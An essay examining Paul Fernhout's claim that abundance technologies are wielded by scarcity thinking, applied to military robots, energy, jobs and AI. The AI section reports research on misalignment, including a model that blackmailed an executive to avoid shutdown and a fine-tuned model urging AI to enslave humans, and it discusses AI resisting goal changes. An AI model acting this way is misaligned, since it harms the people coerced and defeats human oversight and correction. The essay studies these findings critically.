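# Paul D. Fernhout on technologies of abundance in the hands of people thinking in terms of scarcity

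## Who Paul Fernhout is and what the formula says

For years, Paul D. Fernhout ended his emails and forum posts with the sentence "The biggest challenge of the 21st century is the irony of technologies of abundance ..." Fernhout is a software developer and essayist who worked in robotics in the 1980s. He thinks the century's main danger is that people now have tools that could end most material shortages but use them to fight over those shortages. He has applied the formula to weapons, AI, schooling, medicine and copyright, mostly in self-published essays and on mailing lists.

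### From runaway robots to values

According to a profile on The World Transformed, a futurist website, Fernhout was around Hans Moravec's robotics laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University while Moravec was writing *Mind Children*, a book about intelligent machines as humanity's successors. Fernhout also managed a robotics laboratory at Princeton University. The profile is undated but refers to a 2011 video as recent, so it probably appeared that year or soon after.

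Fernhout's work most relevant to the formula is a simulation he wrote around 1987 at North Carolina State University. He described it in a January 2010 comment on quaith's *Evolving Robots Learn To Prey On Each Other* (2010), a story on the technology news site Slashdot. Each two-dimensional robot built itself up from a sea of loose parts, then cut itself apart to make two copies. The first time this worked, one robot started cannibalizing the other to build itself up again. Fernhout had to add a sense of "smell" to stop the robots from taking parts from their own offspring. To his knowledge, it was the first 2D simulation of robots replicating from a sea of parts.

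He presented the simulation in 1988 at a workshop on AI and simulation in Minnesota, and told the audience that destructive robots were easy to make and cooperative ones much harder. A major from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, patted him on the back and told him to keep up the good work. Fernhout has never been sure whether the major meant the work on destructive robots or on cooperative ones.

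He left robotics and artificial life around the end of that decade. One reason, according to the profile, was the fear that advanced technology might "wake up in a bad mood" or replicate out of control. He still considers that an important concern, but he gradually came to think that the values that determine what gets built were a bigger one. He compares this to dog breeding. Any dog may accidentally bite its breeder, but a bite is much more likely from one bred and trained to bite other people. Money spent on robots that bite also can't be spent on robots that carry, herd or care for children.

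This is a change of emphasis more than a change of mind. An accident can still happen to people with excellent values, and the dog comparison gives no estimate of how likely that is. It shifts attention from whether engineers can control a machine to the earlier question of why they wanted it.

### What the terms mean

*Technologies of abundance* are tools that could meet most material needs if people used them for that. In an undated text for the same website, Fernhout lists nanotechnology, biotechnology, nuclear technology, robotics, AI, networking and bureaucracy. He includes bureaucracy because he counts ways of organizing people as tools too. *Hopes for the second decade of the 21st century* (Fernhout, 2009) names "organized engineers" next to nuclear power and rocketry among the things that could build space habitats. But the same tool can also waste abundance, depending on who runs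 it and why. The same post quotes a passage on jobless recoveries, from a Wikipedia article Fernhout had mostly organized, that lists excessive bureaucracy among the ways to absorb abundance through make-work.

The definition includes a technology because of what it could do, whatever it does now, so the formula rests on a factual premise that needs defending. Fernhout believes that the world could have had abundance for everyone decades ago. In *Louis Kelso and the origin of the term post-scarcity* (Fernhout, 2009), he supports this partly by comparing world output per head in 2008, about $10,500, with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's maximum projection for 2100, about $140,000. He asked who would want a conventional job in a world where the average income was that of a millionaire. But $140,000 is the top of a range of projections, and an average doesn't show how income will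 be shared.

*Post-scarcity* is a condition in which most goods can be made so cheaply that everyone's basic needs are easily met, though some things stay scarce. Fernhout had assumed that the anarchist writer Murray Bookchin coined the term in *Post-Scarcity Anarchism* (1971). He then found a blog that said Louis Kelso, the lawyer who devised the employee stock ownership plan, had coined it in the 1950s. A single blog post is weak evidence, and Fernhout himself qualified the claim with "apparently".

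Economists' standard objection to abundance is that human wants are infinite, so there can never be enough. Fernhout took this up in *Artificial Scarcity Is Subject To Massive Deflation* (Fernhout, 2009), a reply in a thread where another member had quoted an essay by Roberto Verzola. Verzola argued that wants have limits, and defined abundance as being able to afford enough of a good to be satisfied. Someone who would be content with five pairs of shoes and can afford two has 40% abundance in shoes and 60% scarcity. Fernhout agreed, and added that even if wants have no limit, what matters at any moment is how fast demand grows compared with the capacity to meet it. If demand grows at a rate g and productive capacity at a faster rate h, the share of capacity that demand uses shrinks in proportion to e^(−(h−g)t). With illustrative growth rates of 3% a year for demand and 5% for capacity, that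 share halves about every 35 years.

The argument holds for shoes and anything else that machines keep getting better at making, but much less well for land with a sea view or another person's time. Fernhout concedes part of this in *My hypothetical H+ Summit presentation* (Fernhout, 2010), slides he sketched for a transhumanist conference but didn't expect to present that year. He noted that abundance of one thing can create scarcity of another, as when plentiful information leaves people short of attention.

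*Artificial scarcity* is a shortage that rules or business practices maintain even though no physical limit requires it. Knowledge is the clearest case. P2P Foundation's *Abundance vs. Scarcity* distinguishes two properties of goods. A good is rival if one person's use physically leaves less for others, and excludable if the law lets an owner shut others out. Knowledge is not rival, so a law that makes it excludable creates a shortage where none existed. On *Peter Eckersley's homepage*, the computer scientist explained the commercial motive. Diamonds cost more than water because they are rarer, and people who sell information would like knowledge to be priced like diamonds. Eckersley nonetheless thought both sides of the dispute were right. The sellers are right at least that somebody must pay for the first copy.

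Fernhout is harsher, and calls artificial scarcity a moral evil. (In December 2009, when he was regretfully preparing to sell a closed-source Android program, he wondered jokingly whether to sell it under the name artificialscarcity.com.) In the Kelso post he went further and argued that capitalism *must* destroy abundance wherever it appears, by war, taxation or regulation, to keep functioning. That seems too strong, because his own favorite example of abundance, computing, arose in a competitive market. By his account, the machines he bought grew a million-fold in capacity for the same price over three decades.

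*Scarcity thinking* is the assumption that there is not enough to go around, so people have to compete, hoard or fight. Fernhout illustrates it with two thirsty people who have just discovered a Great Lake and try to drown each other in it because each fears the water will run out. The lake obviously holds enough for both, but the parties to a real dispute often disagree about whether there is enough, and when the shortage is real, the fear is well founded.

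One of Fernhout's examples complicates the word "thinking" in his formula. *mass production and p2p production, was ecovillage and communities* (Fernhout, 2009) discusses Adam, a laboratory robot that forms and tests hypotheses in biology. Fernhout was glad to see a machine take over tedious work with dangerous chemicals, but he also saw that it would eliminate entry-level jobs for young biologists in a society "where you are either employed or destitute". A young biologist has good reason to fear Adam, because research money is limited and rent is due. This scarcity comes from the rules for distributing income, so a change in the biologist's attitude would not help. Fernhout seems to accept this, since he writes of a scarcity-oriented "socioeconomic system" as well as scarcity-oriented values. His formula makes more sense if "thinking" covers both the system and the values.

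The remaining word, *irony*, is Fernhout's term for the mismatch between what a tool could do about a shortage and its use in fighting over that shortage. His main example is the nuclear missile, which people build with skills that could supply energy and then use to threaten each other over oil. Irony requires that the people fighting already have the remedy, so the word depends on the same factual premise as "technologies of abundance". If the tool could not have relieved the shortage, the conflict would be an ordinary one with better weapons. "Mistake" would be the wrong word because the missile works as its designers intended, and "tragedy" would suit people who fight because there truly isn't enough.

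Fernhout's sense of urgency comes from the *singularity*, a hypothetical point after which machine intelligence changes the world too fast to foresee. The conference slides raise the possibility that the path into a singularity could affect the path through it, the way a space probe's approach to a planet determines where the planet's gravity sends it. If so, the values people hold beforehand matter a good deal.

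### Hogan's novel and Einstein's saying

In June 2010 Fernhout wrote that he had "kind of borrowed" the theme from James P. Hogan's science fiction novel *Voyage from Yesteryear* (1982), and that he hoped to hand out free copies at the conference. In the novel, robots have raised the first generation of settlers on a distant planet, where machines supply whatever people need and nobody uses money. A ship then arrives from Earth with soldiers, officials and a plan to take charge. Both groups have advanced technology, but the settlers expect plenty while the newcomers expect shortage.

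When Fernhout first read the book, he thought it absurd that the newcomers would cling to their ideology for so long with abundance in front of them. The World Transformed reports that he has since come to find the book "all too prescient". A novelist can stipulate that there is enough for everyone, so the story isn't evidence that there is. But the formula is based partly on the story's claim that people's habits of thought can outlive the conditions that produced them.

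The other source is a saying that Fernhout attributes to Albert Einstein: "The release of atom power has changed everything except our way of thinking". Fernhout's version adds that the solution lies in the heart of mankind, and that Einstein, had he only known, should have become a watchmaker. These three remarks have separate histories. The first is close to a line in a fundraising telegram sent in Einstein's name for the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists in May 1946, in which he wrote that the unleashed power of the atom had changed everything "save our modes of thinking". The second echoes an interview that the *New York Times Magazine* published the following month under the title "The Real Problem Is in the Hearts of Men". The watchmaker line is doubtful, because quotation collections trace it to the *New Statesman* in 1965, ten years after Einstein's death.

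The part that Fernhout relies on is thus close to authentic, but unlike Einstein, he extends it from the atom to every powerful technology and specifies which way of thinking has failed to change. In 1946 Einstein was worried about war between sovereign states armed with atomic bombs. Fernhout adds the claim that such wars come from a mistaken fear of scarcity, and he needs separate arguments for it.

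### When the formula appeared

Fernhout's mailing-list posts make it possible to date the wording fairly closely:

- In June 2009 Fernhout quoted a summary of Bookchin's book that contains the phrase "a technology of abundance", so part of the vocabulary was already in front of him.
- On 16 September and again on 6 November 2009 he signed posts to the P2P Research list without the formula.
- On 28 December 2009 Fernhout gave part of a post the heading "the central irony of the 21st century". He called overcoming the use of "tools of abundance" under a scarcity ideology the century's most important challenge. The signature was still only a name and a web address.
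- On 27 February 2010 the complete sentence stood under *Langdon Winner's homepage essay on cyberlibertarianism* (Fernhout, 2010), a post to the Open Manufacturing list.

The signature therefore probably dates from January or February 2010. This isn't certain, because the posts went to different lists and people sometimes vary their signatures between lists. Still, the December post reads like a first draft of the sentence.

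Most of the February post is a long quotation from an essay by Winner, a political theorist of technology, who complains that internet enthusiasts rarely ask who gains from the internet, who loses and who gets to decide. Fernhout agreed with much of the essay, but his formula describes the people who hold the technologies only by how they think. It leaves out who they are and how they came to hold them.

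The wording varied afterwards. The June 2010 slides have "tools of abundance wielded by a scarcity mindset", and the profile has "biggest problem" where the signature has "biggest challenge". The most significant change is the addition of "still" in later signatures, which refer to those "still thinking in terms of scarcity". The word implies that scarcity thinking once fitted the world and no longer does. Fernhout says much the same when he blames "cultural inertia" and values left over from a previous millennium. But he also suggests that the Garden of Eden story may record a change from abundance-minded hunter-gatherers to scarcity-minded farmers. On that account, scarcity thinking itself began partly with population growth and powerful bureaucracies.

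## Why Fernhout thinks robotic militaries defeat their own purpose

Fernhout argues that a country with the skills to build a robotic military could use those skills to end much of the shortage it is preparing to fight over. In one essay, he calls recognizing this irony a key to transcending militarism. He makes the same argument in his text for The World Transformed and on the first of the slides he sketched in June 2010.

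### What else the weapons could have been

In the text for the website, Fernhout sets each weapon beside a peaceful use of the same technology:

- People build nuclear missiles to fight over oil fields, when the same advanced materials could go into nuclear or renewable power plants.
- People engineer plagues for ethnic conflicts over farmland, when biotechnology could help feed every group.
- People build military robots to make others work like machines, when factory robots could do the work.

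The slides extend the point to a modern infantry soldier's ordinary equipment, because an economy that can make that equipment can also make many other things.

Some of these examples fit better than others. Missiles and power plants share some engineering, but the United States and the Soviet Union built most of their missiles because they feared each other, and oil was a minor reason. The Soviet Union engineered pathogens for war, but for use against rival powers, not to gain farmland. The robot example is the hardest to take literally, since nobody uses drones to force people to work on an assembly line. Fernhout seems to mean that armed force protects an economic order in which most people must take dull jobs to live.

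His real-world example is the American drone program. According to The World Transformed, he thinks the US spent public money on drones partly because it feared limited oil supplies, when similar sums could have paid for robots that help people and build solar-thermal plants, which use heat from concentrated sunlight to make electricity. Fernhout wrote that American drones had already flown more than a million hours, and that one of President Obama's first orders led to strikes that allegedly killed three children in Pakistan along with suspected militants.

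The oil motive is Fernhout's interpretation. Pakistan exports almost no oil, and the US government justified the strikes as self-defense against al-Qaeda and its allies. Oil may help explain why the United States cared so much about the wider region, but it does much less to explain a particular strike.

Put in steps, the argument is roughly this:

1. An advanced weapon takes engineers, materials, factories and computing power.
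2. The same resources could relieve most of the shortage that makes people afraid.
3. Whatever goes into the weapon does not go into the remedy, so the shortage lasts longer.
4. The weapon is also a new danger, because technology amplifies whatever people use it for and powerful weapons spread.
5. The country therefore ends up with the old shortage and a new threat.

The diversion of resources was certainly large. Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *Robots Ethics War* (2010) put US federal research spending for that fiscal year at about $143 billion, with about 60% for national defense and 20% for health. That is roughly $86 billion against $29 billion. It put all military and defense-related programs at about $1 trillion, which matches the "trillion-dollar-a-year" budget that Fernhout wants to redirect. (The Pentagon's own budget was nearer $700 billion.)

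But money spent on weapons research sometimes has civilian benefits too. The internet grew out of a network that the Pentagon's research agency paid for, and military satellites were early users of solar cells. Fernhout could answer that paying for these technologies directly would have been cheaper, which is plausible but hard to check.

Timing is a bigger problem, because a power plant takes years to build and a government that expects an invasion this spring can't respond with one. The argument works best for a rich country choosing how to spend the next 20 years of research money, which fits the United States in 2010 better than it fits most countries with a hostile neighbor.

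The claim about new dangers has some support in the history of military robots. Common Dreams' *The Age of the Killer Robot is No Longer a Sci-Fi Fantasy* (2010) reported that soldiers controlled most of these machines remotely, often from 7,500 miles away, and that insurgents kept inventing ways to block the signal. Robots that lost contact shut down, so the military began building ones that could make their own decisions under preset rules when the link failed. This was a sensible response to jamming, but it meant that the robots would act without a human controller when an enemy was interfering with them.

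Fernhout probably emphasizes irony, rather than cruelty or waste, because he wants to persuade. A supporter of a weapons program can agree that the weapon is cruel and expensive and still think it necessary. Fernhout disputes that necessity by arguing that if the missile's builders could have replaced the oil, they didn't need the missile. He seems to hope that people who notice this will find the weapon absurd and stop wanting to pay for it. He also thinks many people can't imagine a different world until it is "staring them in the face", so he wants working examples of abundance as well as arguments.

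Fernhout doesn't give evidence that noticing the irony changes anyone's mind about defense, and it might not. Someone could agree that both countries would be better off building power plants, yet conclude that only the other country needs persuading.

### Other ways to be secure

Fernhout thinks some threats are real. In the slides, he grants that security is "always important" and warns that people who lose the ability to adapt are "sitting ducks for predators". He wants to change how people protect themselves and whom the protection covers.

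*Extrinsic security* means defending something fragile, such as by posting guards along a pipeline. *Intrinsic security* means building the system so that it is hard to disrupt. For example, an attacker can't black out a whole town by destroying one power station if most of the houses have solar panels and batteries. Fernhout takes this distinction from the energy analyst Amory Lovins, who wrote *Brittle Power* (1982) with Hunter Lovins. The book was a study for the Pentagon of how easily saboteurs or accidents could cut off America's energy.

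*Unilateral security* means seeking safety for one side at the expense of others, and *mutual security* means arrangements that make all sides safer. Here Fernhout cites Morton Deutsch, a social psychologist who studied conflict resolution. The telephone and teletype links that nuclear powers set up to prevent accidental war are an example of mutual security, because each side is safer when the other can check a false alarm.

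Fernhout often treats intrinsic security and mutual security as one idea. *The need for FOSS intelligence tools for sensemaking etc* (Fernhout, 2010), a post to the Open Manufacturing list, proposes that intelligence agencies fund free and open source software that civilians could use to plan healthier and more resilient communities. He expected this to reduce global tensions through local prosperity and "intrinsic mutual security". But a system can be intrinsically secure without being mutually secure. If one nuclear power moves its whole population into deep shelters, it becomes much harder to destroy, and its rivals may reasonably suspect that it plans to strike first.

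Biotechnology raises a similar problem. Fernhout asks in the slides why hobbyists should do genetic engineering in their kitchens without containment equipment when society could afford thousands of safer labs, perhaps one in every community. These labs would probably reduce accidents, but they would also give more people the equipment to make something dangerous on purpose.

Ukraine is a more recent test of the Lovins idea. Since 2022, Russia has repeatedly struck Ukraine's large power stations and substations, which are easy to find and slow to replace. Ukrainians have responded by adding small generators, batteries and solar panels, and by asking their allies for as much air defense as they can get. Intrinsic security seems to reduce the need for guards and weapons but not remove it, at least for a country already under attack.

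### The two swimmers

Some illustrative numbers, which are not Fernhout's, help show when his image of two thirsty people drowning each other in a Great Lake works as an argument.

Lake Erie, the smallest of the Great Lakes by volume, holds about 480 cubic kilometers of water. Two people who each drank three liters a day for 80 years would use less than a billionth of it. Count a life with plenty of water as 10 and drowning as 0. Suppose that someone who attacks without warning survives 90% of the time and the victim survives 10% of the time. If both attack, each has an even chance. One swimmer's expected payoffs are then:

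| | The other shares | The other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Share | 10 | 1 |
| Attack | 9 | 5 |

If the other person is going to share, sharing gives 10 and attacking gives 9, because the attacker risks drowning to win water they could already drink. Fernhout is right that fighting is foolish when water is the only stake and neither person expects an attack.

The answer changes if each person fears the other will attack. Let *p* be the chance that the other person attacks. Sharing is then worth 10 − 9*p* and attacking is worth 9 − 4*p*, so sharing is better only if *p* is below 20%. Two people who know how much water the lake holds will still fight if each puts the chance of attack at 30%. Telling them about the water helps only if it makes them less suspicious of each other.

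The strategist Thomas Schelling described this kind of danger in *Arms and Influence* (1966). Isegoria's *The worst military confrontation…* (2026) gives his example of Europe in 1914, where railroads and army reserves made mobilization hard to stop once it had begun. A country that paused might also be caught unready.

Intrinsic security does help the swimmers. Suppose both wear life jackets, so that a surprise attacker survives 60% of the time and the victim 40%. Sharing is now better as long as *p* is below 80%. Striking first has lost most of its advantage, even though neither swimmer has learned anything about the water or become more generous. This is probably the best argument for Fernhout's approach to security, and it would work even if his account of scarcity thinking were wrong.

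It works much less well when the swimmers want something they can't share. Suppose the lake contains an island that each believes belongs to their people alone, worth an extra 30 to a sole owner and nothing to anyone who has to share it. Without life jackets, a surprise attack on a peaceful rival is worth 36 (90% of 40), against 10 for leaving things as they are. With life jackets, it is still worth 24. More water makes no difference. Tossing a coin for the island would be worth 25 to each swimmer beforehand, compared with 20 for an open fight, but the loser would then have a strong reason to attack.

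### Fear, honor and promises

Real wars often look more like the later versions of the lake than the first. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025), an essay in the *Texas National Security Review*, discusses unmanned warfare in terms of fear, honor and interest. These three motives come from Thucydides' history of the war between Athens and Sparta, where Athenian ambassadors cite them to justify their empire and explain why they would fight to keep it.

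Fernhout's formula deals fairly well with interest when the interest is in oil or farmland. It covers fear only when people are afraid of running out of something. Honor is the hardest for it to cover, because technology can't make every city the leading city in Greece. A shortage of land or fuel also explains little of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Russia was already the largest country in the world and one of the biggest oil exporters, and Vladimir Putin justified the invasion mainly by NATO's expansion and by claims about Russian history.

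Fernhout gives a partial answer in the slides, where he quotes the religious scholar James Carse. Carse distinguished finite games, which people play to win, from infinite games, which they play to keep the game going and bring in more players. A country that saw its relations with others as an infinite game would care less about coming first. This extends abundance thinking from goods to status, and it may well be good advice, but it doesn't cover how to deal with a neighbor that is still playing to win.

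In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon raised a different problem for any account of war. Both sides lose something by fighting, so there is usually a settlement they would both prefer, even when the thing they want is scarce. Suppose country A has a 60% chance of winning a war against country B, and each side would lose the equivalent of 10% of the prize by fighting. Fighting is then worth 50% of the prize to A and 30% to B, so both would do better with any deal that gives A between 50% and 70% and B the rest.

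Fearon asked why states sometimes fail to reach such a deal. One reason is that each state knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has an incentive to bluff. Another is that a state may be unable to convince the other that it will keep the deal later. On this view, scarcity alone doesn't explain a war, and it's unclear how much peace abundance would bring by itself.

The same reasoning gives some support to Fernhout's conclusion about robots. Suppose A is building a robot army that will raise its chance of winning to 90% next year. A could then refuse any deal worth less than 80% of the prize, which would leave B with at most 20%. Fighting now is worth 30% of the prize to B, so B may decide to attack before the robots are ready unless A can convincingly promise not to use its new advantage. A's attempt to make itself safer would then have caused a war, even though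 neither side had misjudged how much there was to divide.

In 2010, other writers made a separate argument that military robots may be self-defeating. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society worried that they could make war more likely, and Common Dreams published the complaint that they make war easier for the aggressor. A leader who sends machines has fewer soldiers' deaths to explain to voters. In the example above, if robots cut A's losses from fighting from 10% of the prize to 2%, A will refuse anything below 58%. The range of deals that both sides prefer to war shrinks from 20 percentage points to 12, so a smaller misjudgment is enough to start a war.

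Taken alone, this argument would also count against body armor and battlefield medicine, which reduce deaths and injuries in war and which hardly anyone wants to withhold. Robots differ in degree, since they can take one side's soldiers out of danger altogether. The argument also doesn't need Fernhout's premise that there could be enough for everyone, and would apply to a war over something that really was scarce.

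### Cheap solar power and military budgets

Fernhout asked why the Middle East was still so strategically important to the United States when General Electric, which made equipment for both nuclear and fossil fuel power, was predicting that solar power might be cheaper than either by 2015. In the slides, he cited Lovins's claim that renewable energy combined with efficiency had been cheaper than fossil fuels since the 1970s, counting the costs people pay through taxes, medical bills and environmental disasters.

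The General Electric forecast was right about the direction but a few years early for the world average. According to the International Renewable Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, electricity from new large solar plants cost an average of about 4.3 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2024, about 90% less than in 2010 and about 41% less than the cheapest new fossil fuel alternative. That figure covers generation and leaves out most of the cost of having power at night.

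Military spending rose as solar power got cheaper. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that the world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2024, 37% more than in 2015 after inflation. Part of the increase reflects a larger world economy, but military spending grew slightly faster than output.

Fernhout could fairly say that this is what the formula describes. A remedy became available and people kept arming themselves, as he would expect if habits of thought outlast the conditions that produced them. A critic could say that the increase had little to do with energy, and that Russia's invasion of Ukraine explains much of it. Both readings fit the totals. Solar panels are also only a partial substitute for oil, which mostly powers vehicles, so even someone who accepts Fernhout's account wouldn't expect cheap solar electricity to end competition over oil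 within a decade.

A better test would be whether countries that stop depending on imported fuel become less willing to fight over it. The United States became a net exporter of petroleum in 2020 and still kept its bases in the Persian Gulf in the following years. Fernhout might attribute this to cultural inertia, but American planners also cared about the world oil price, their allies' supplies and Iran, and solar panels at home would not have resolved any of these concerns.

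## The same argument applied to AI, and the changes Fernhout proposes

A country that builds missiles to fight over oil can still notice its mistake and build the power plants later, but Fernhout thinks people may not get a second try with AI. In his text for The World Transformed, he wrote that the direction people take out of a singularity may depend heavily on the direction they took into it. He was still making this argument in autumn 2025, in Slashdot comments urging a more compassionate economy before anyone builds human-level AI.

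The idea of an approaching singularity has spread to people who run AI laboratories. DeepMind's founder, Demis Hassabis, has said we are "standing in the foothills of the singularity", according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026).

### The way in and the way out

Fernhout warns against building "sociopathic" AIs, by which he seems to mean systems that help their owners corner a market or help an army win, and give no weight to anyone else. Technology amplifies whatever people use it for, so he expects these aims to have much larger effects as AI gets more powerful. He asks what such an AI would do after a singularity if the United States was already killing children with robots before one. He also worries that an AI with no malice might judge people by the ethical standards they applied to each other.

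Fernhout grants that better technology will make social problems easier to solve. But if people wait for advanced AI to fix poverty and war, today's conflicts may determine what kind of AI they get. He therefore wants to ease those conflicts now, with existing tools.

The World Transformed reports that Fernhout himself expects AI to grow far beyond whatever people first made it for, so it's not obvious why the original aims would last. They might last because an AI with a goal would usually resist having that goal changed, since a changed AI would no longer pursue it. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, made this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). A simpler reason is that whoever has the best AI first may use it to stay ahead, in which case the owner's aims last even if the AI has none.

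Fernhout's argument also depends on what kind of process a singularity is. His comparison with a space probe passing a planet fits if a small change on the way in becomes a large change on the way out. A singularity might instead be like a marble dropped into a bowl, which ends up at the bottom wherever it enters. Someone who thinks any sufficiently capable AI will seek power, whatever its builders wanted, expects something more like the bowl and would put most of their effort into technical control.

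Timing is also a problem. Fernhout wrote that society and technology have so much momentum that people can neither go back nor stand still. If he is right, people have to replace much of their economic system before AI companies finish their work, and changes of that size have usually taken decades. Slowing AI down would give reformers more time, but he doesn't propose it in his text.

### Dogs that bite on purpose and by accident

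Fernhout applies his dog-breeding comparison to commercial competition as well as war. He thinks an AI built to hurt business rivals is also more likely to harm its makers than one that wasn't built to hurt anyone.

An experiment with language models gives this some support. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave alarming answers about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a security class. The code was the same, but writing it no longer looked like an attempt to harm anyone.

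But a model can also misbehave when nobody has trained it to. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic gave 16 models from several companies harmless business goals and control of email at fictional firms. In one scenario, the model read that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut the model down. Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had trained to be helpful and harmless, blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other options and knew of no such case in real use.

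Neither paper discusses Fernhout. He could answer that every company in the second experiment was competing to sell AI, so the experiment doesn't show what generous builders would produce. That's fair, but a charity that used the same training methods would probably get similar behavior. Good motives might lead it to test more and release later, which would help, but it would still have to work out how to make the model safe.

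Fernhout partly agrees. In another Slashdot comment, he wrote that stable, cooperative AI may be much harder to make than people expected in the 1980s, since evolution took many millions of years to shape human minds. AIs might seem cooperative for a few years and then go wrong, perhaps after replacing humanity, leaving this part of the universe without awareness. A kinder economy would not remove this worry about accidents.

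### The AI companies

Fernhout has also commented on Google's and OpenAI's preparations for advanced AI. In April 2025, 404 Media's *Google DeepMind Is Hiring a 'Post-AGI' Research Scientist* described a job studying how artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most mental work, would affect economics, law, health and education. That December, OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness to lead its work on new risks of severe harm. Slashdot's *OpenAI is Hiring a New 'Head of Preparedness' to Predict/Mitigate AI's Harms* (2025) reported a salary of $555,000 plus equity.

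Fernhout's main complaint is that corporate AI serves its owners first. In autumn 2025 he wrote that it was "insane" for competitive companies to create "digital AI slaves". He argued that the slaves will either revolt or obey a master who is not the customer using them. By this reasoning, a scientist who studies the effects of AGI can't change much if competition has already determined the AI's purpose. Customers have some protection because they can leave a product that works against them, but only if they notice the problem and have a better alternative.

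Around the same time, Fernhout speculated about why companies wanted such huge data centers. A company could raise money to offer AI to the public, then spend a "testing phase" of weeks or months using most of its chips as one system to trade shares. With billions in profit it could buy out its investors, and with trillions it could buy its competitors or the laws it needed. He thought this more likely in the near term than an AI plotting its own takeover. (He also wondered whether he had been reading too many books about supervillains.)

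The speculation doesn't explain data centers well. Training a large model takes many thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, which is reason enough to put them in one place. Cornering a market is also hard, because exchanges can change the rules. When the Hunt brothers tried to corner silver, the main New York exchange restricted purchases made with borrowed money in January 1980, and by late March the price had fallen by more than three-quarters.

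Fernhout asked in another comment whether a tax on share sales might curb harmful algorithmic trading, and gave the Philippines' 0.6% tax as an example. A tax of that size would make any strategy that earns 0.05% per trade unprofitable. It would also make ordinary trading more expensive, and Fernhout wondered whether it might hurt everyone by making shares harder to buy and sell quickly. The Philippines had already cut the rate to 0.1% in July 2025.

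Fernhout's more everyday example of the irony is robocalls and fraud. People can now talk to almost anyone on Earth for almost nothing, and criminals use this to steal until nobody wants to answer the phone. Fernhout also worries that attacks are improving faster than defenses, which cheaper technology can cause. Suppose, for illustration, that a call costs one cent and one call in 10,000 brings in $500, so the average call brings in five cents. Filters that stop more than 80% of calls make the business unprofitable. If AI voices cut the cost to a tenth of a cent, the filters have to stop more than 98%.

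This example raises a difficulty for Fernhout's remedy, because a few thousand criminals can ruin the telephone for everyone even if most people stop thinking in terms of scarcity. The same would be true of AI if one careless or hostile group could do enormous damage with it.

### Fear of AI as projection

Fernhout also thinks that some fears of AI reveal more about the people who have them than about AI. He made this point in a comment, probably in reply to the December 2025 Slashdot story *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?* The story summarized an essay by James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities, who noted that the people predicting superintelligence most loudly are the ones building it.

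Fernhout drew on Alfie Kohn, a critic of competition, and the science fiction writer Ted Chiang. Kohn argues in *No Contest* (1986) that people compete partly to hold off feelings of worthlessness. New Savanna's *Ted Chiang on ethical blindness, capitalism and the rogue impulses* (2022) reproduces part of a 2017 BuzzFeed essay in which Chiang discusses Elon Musk's example of an AI that is given the task of picking strawberries and ends up destroying civilization to grow more of them. Chiang thought Musk was describing how technology companies already behave when they put growth ahead of everything else, and that their owners assume a powerful AI would do the same.

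Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) replied that the resemblance is not evidence of what AI will do. Stars resemble fusion power plants, but nobody concludes from this that people will never build such plants. The fear also predates Silicon Valley's billionaires. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that machines would eventually take control.

Fernhout concedes that some of the fears are well founded, and his own argument gives a reason. A person's competitiveness is normally a reason to discount their fear of a ruthless AI, but less so when they are paying for the AI and deciding what it should maximize.

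### Jobs and income

Fernhout's economic proposals rest on his view that the "income-through-jobs link" is breaking. The phrase comes from *The Triple Revolution*, a memorandum that a group of academics and activists sent to President Johnson in 1964. Most people get their share of what an economy produces by selling their work, but in *Beyond a Jobless Recovery* (2010), an essay he still quotes on Slashdot, Fernhout argues that most paid work is losing value compared with automation, better design and the output of volunteers.

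Suppose a machine can do a warehouse worker's job for $4 an hour. Employers then have little reason to pay a person more than that, even if the warehouse is more productive than ever. The goods get cheaper, but rent may not, and the savings go first to whoever owns the machine. An economy could therefore produce more than enough for everyone while many people could not afford what it produced.

Fernhout's example is the Great Depression, when Americans went hungry near full grain silos. He quotes a history that counts 110 deaths from hunger in New York City in 1934. In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), the economist Amartya Sen argued more generally that people can starve without any large fall in the food supply if they lose the means to buy food, as many did in Bengal in 1943. These cases are good evidence that an ample food supply alone doesn't keep people fed, though they don't show that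 AI will end most paid work.

Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, doubts that it will. Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back*, from January 2026, reports his argument that farming fell from 81% of American employment in 1810 to 1% today while people found new work. Thompson expects some work to stay valuable because a human does it, since people want human company. He also finds it implausible that an AI could replace all labor and still obey human property law.

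Thompson doesn't discuss Fernhout. The farming example shows that new work appeared when machines replaced muscle, and former farmworkers could do things tractors couldn't. It's less reassuring about machines that can also learn the new jobs. Human company will probably stay valuable, but a podcast with a million listeners employs only a few people. Thompson's point about property law is a better objection to Fernhout's picture of an owner who uses AI to take everything, though Fernhout also allows for an AI that revolts.

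### The program

Fernhout's 2010 essay names four alternatives to relying on jobs: a basic income, a gift economy, stronger local subsistence and planning based on resources. Fernhout spells these out for The World Transformed and adds several others:

- **Basic income:** $2,000 a month for every person everywhere, which he describes as Social Security and Medicare regardless of age.
- **Gifts and local production:** a public delivery network to move unwanted goods to people who want them, plus gardening robots, recycling machines and 3D printers that can make solar panels.
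- **Planning:** more democratic decisions about resources in governments and companies, with the internet making it easier to take part.
- **Public knowledge:** shorter copyright or none, fewer patents, and free licenses for any digital work that gets even 1% of its funding from taxes or charity.
- **Tools for public issues:** free software that helps people analyze complicated questions and model other kinds of economy.
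- **Military money:** a shift of the US military budget toward infrastructure that is hard to disrupt, and eventually toward space habitats that can copy themselves.

He hopes these changes will also make people less afraid, since someone with a secure income and a machine that makes solar panels has less reason to think in terms of scarcity.

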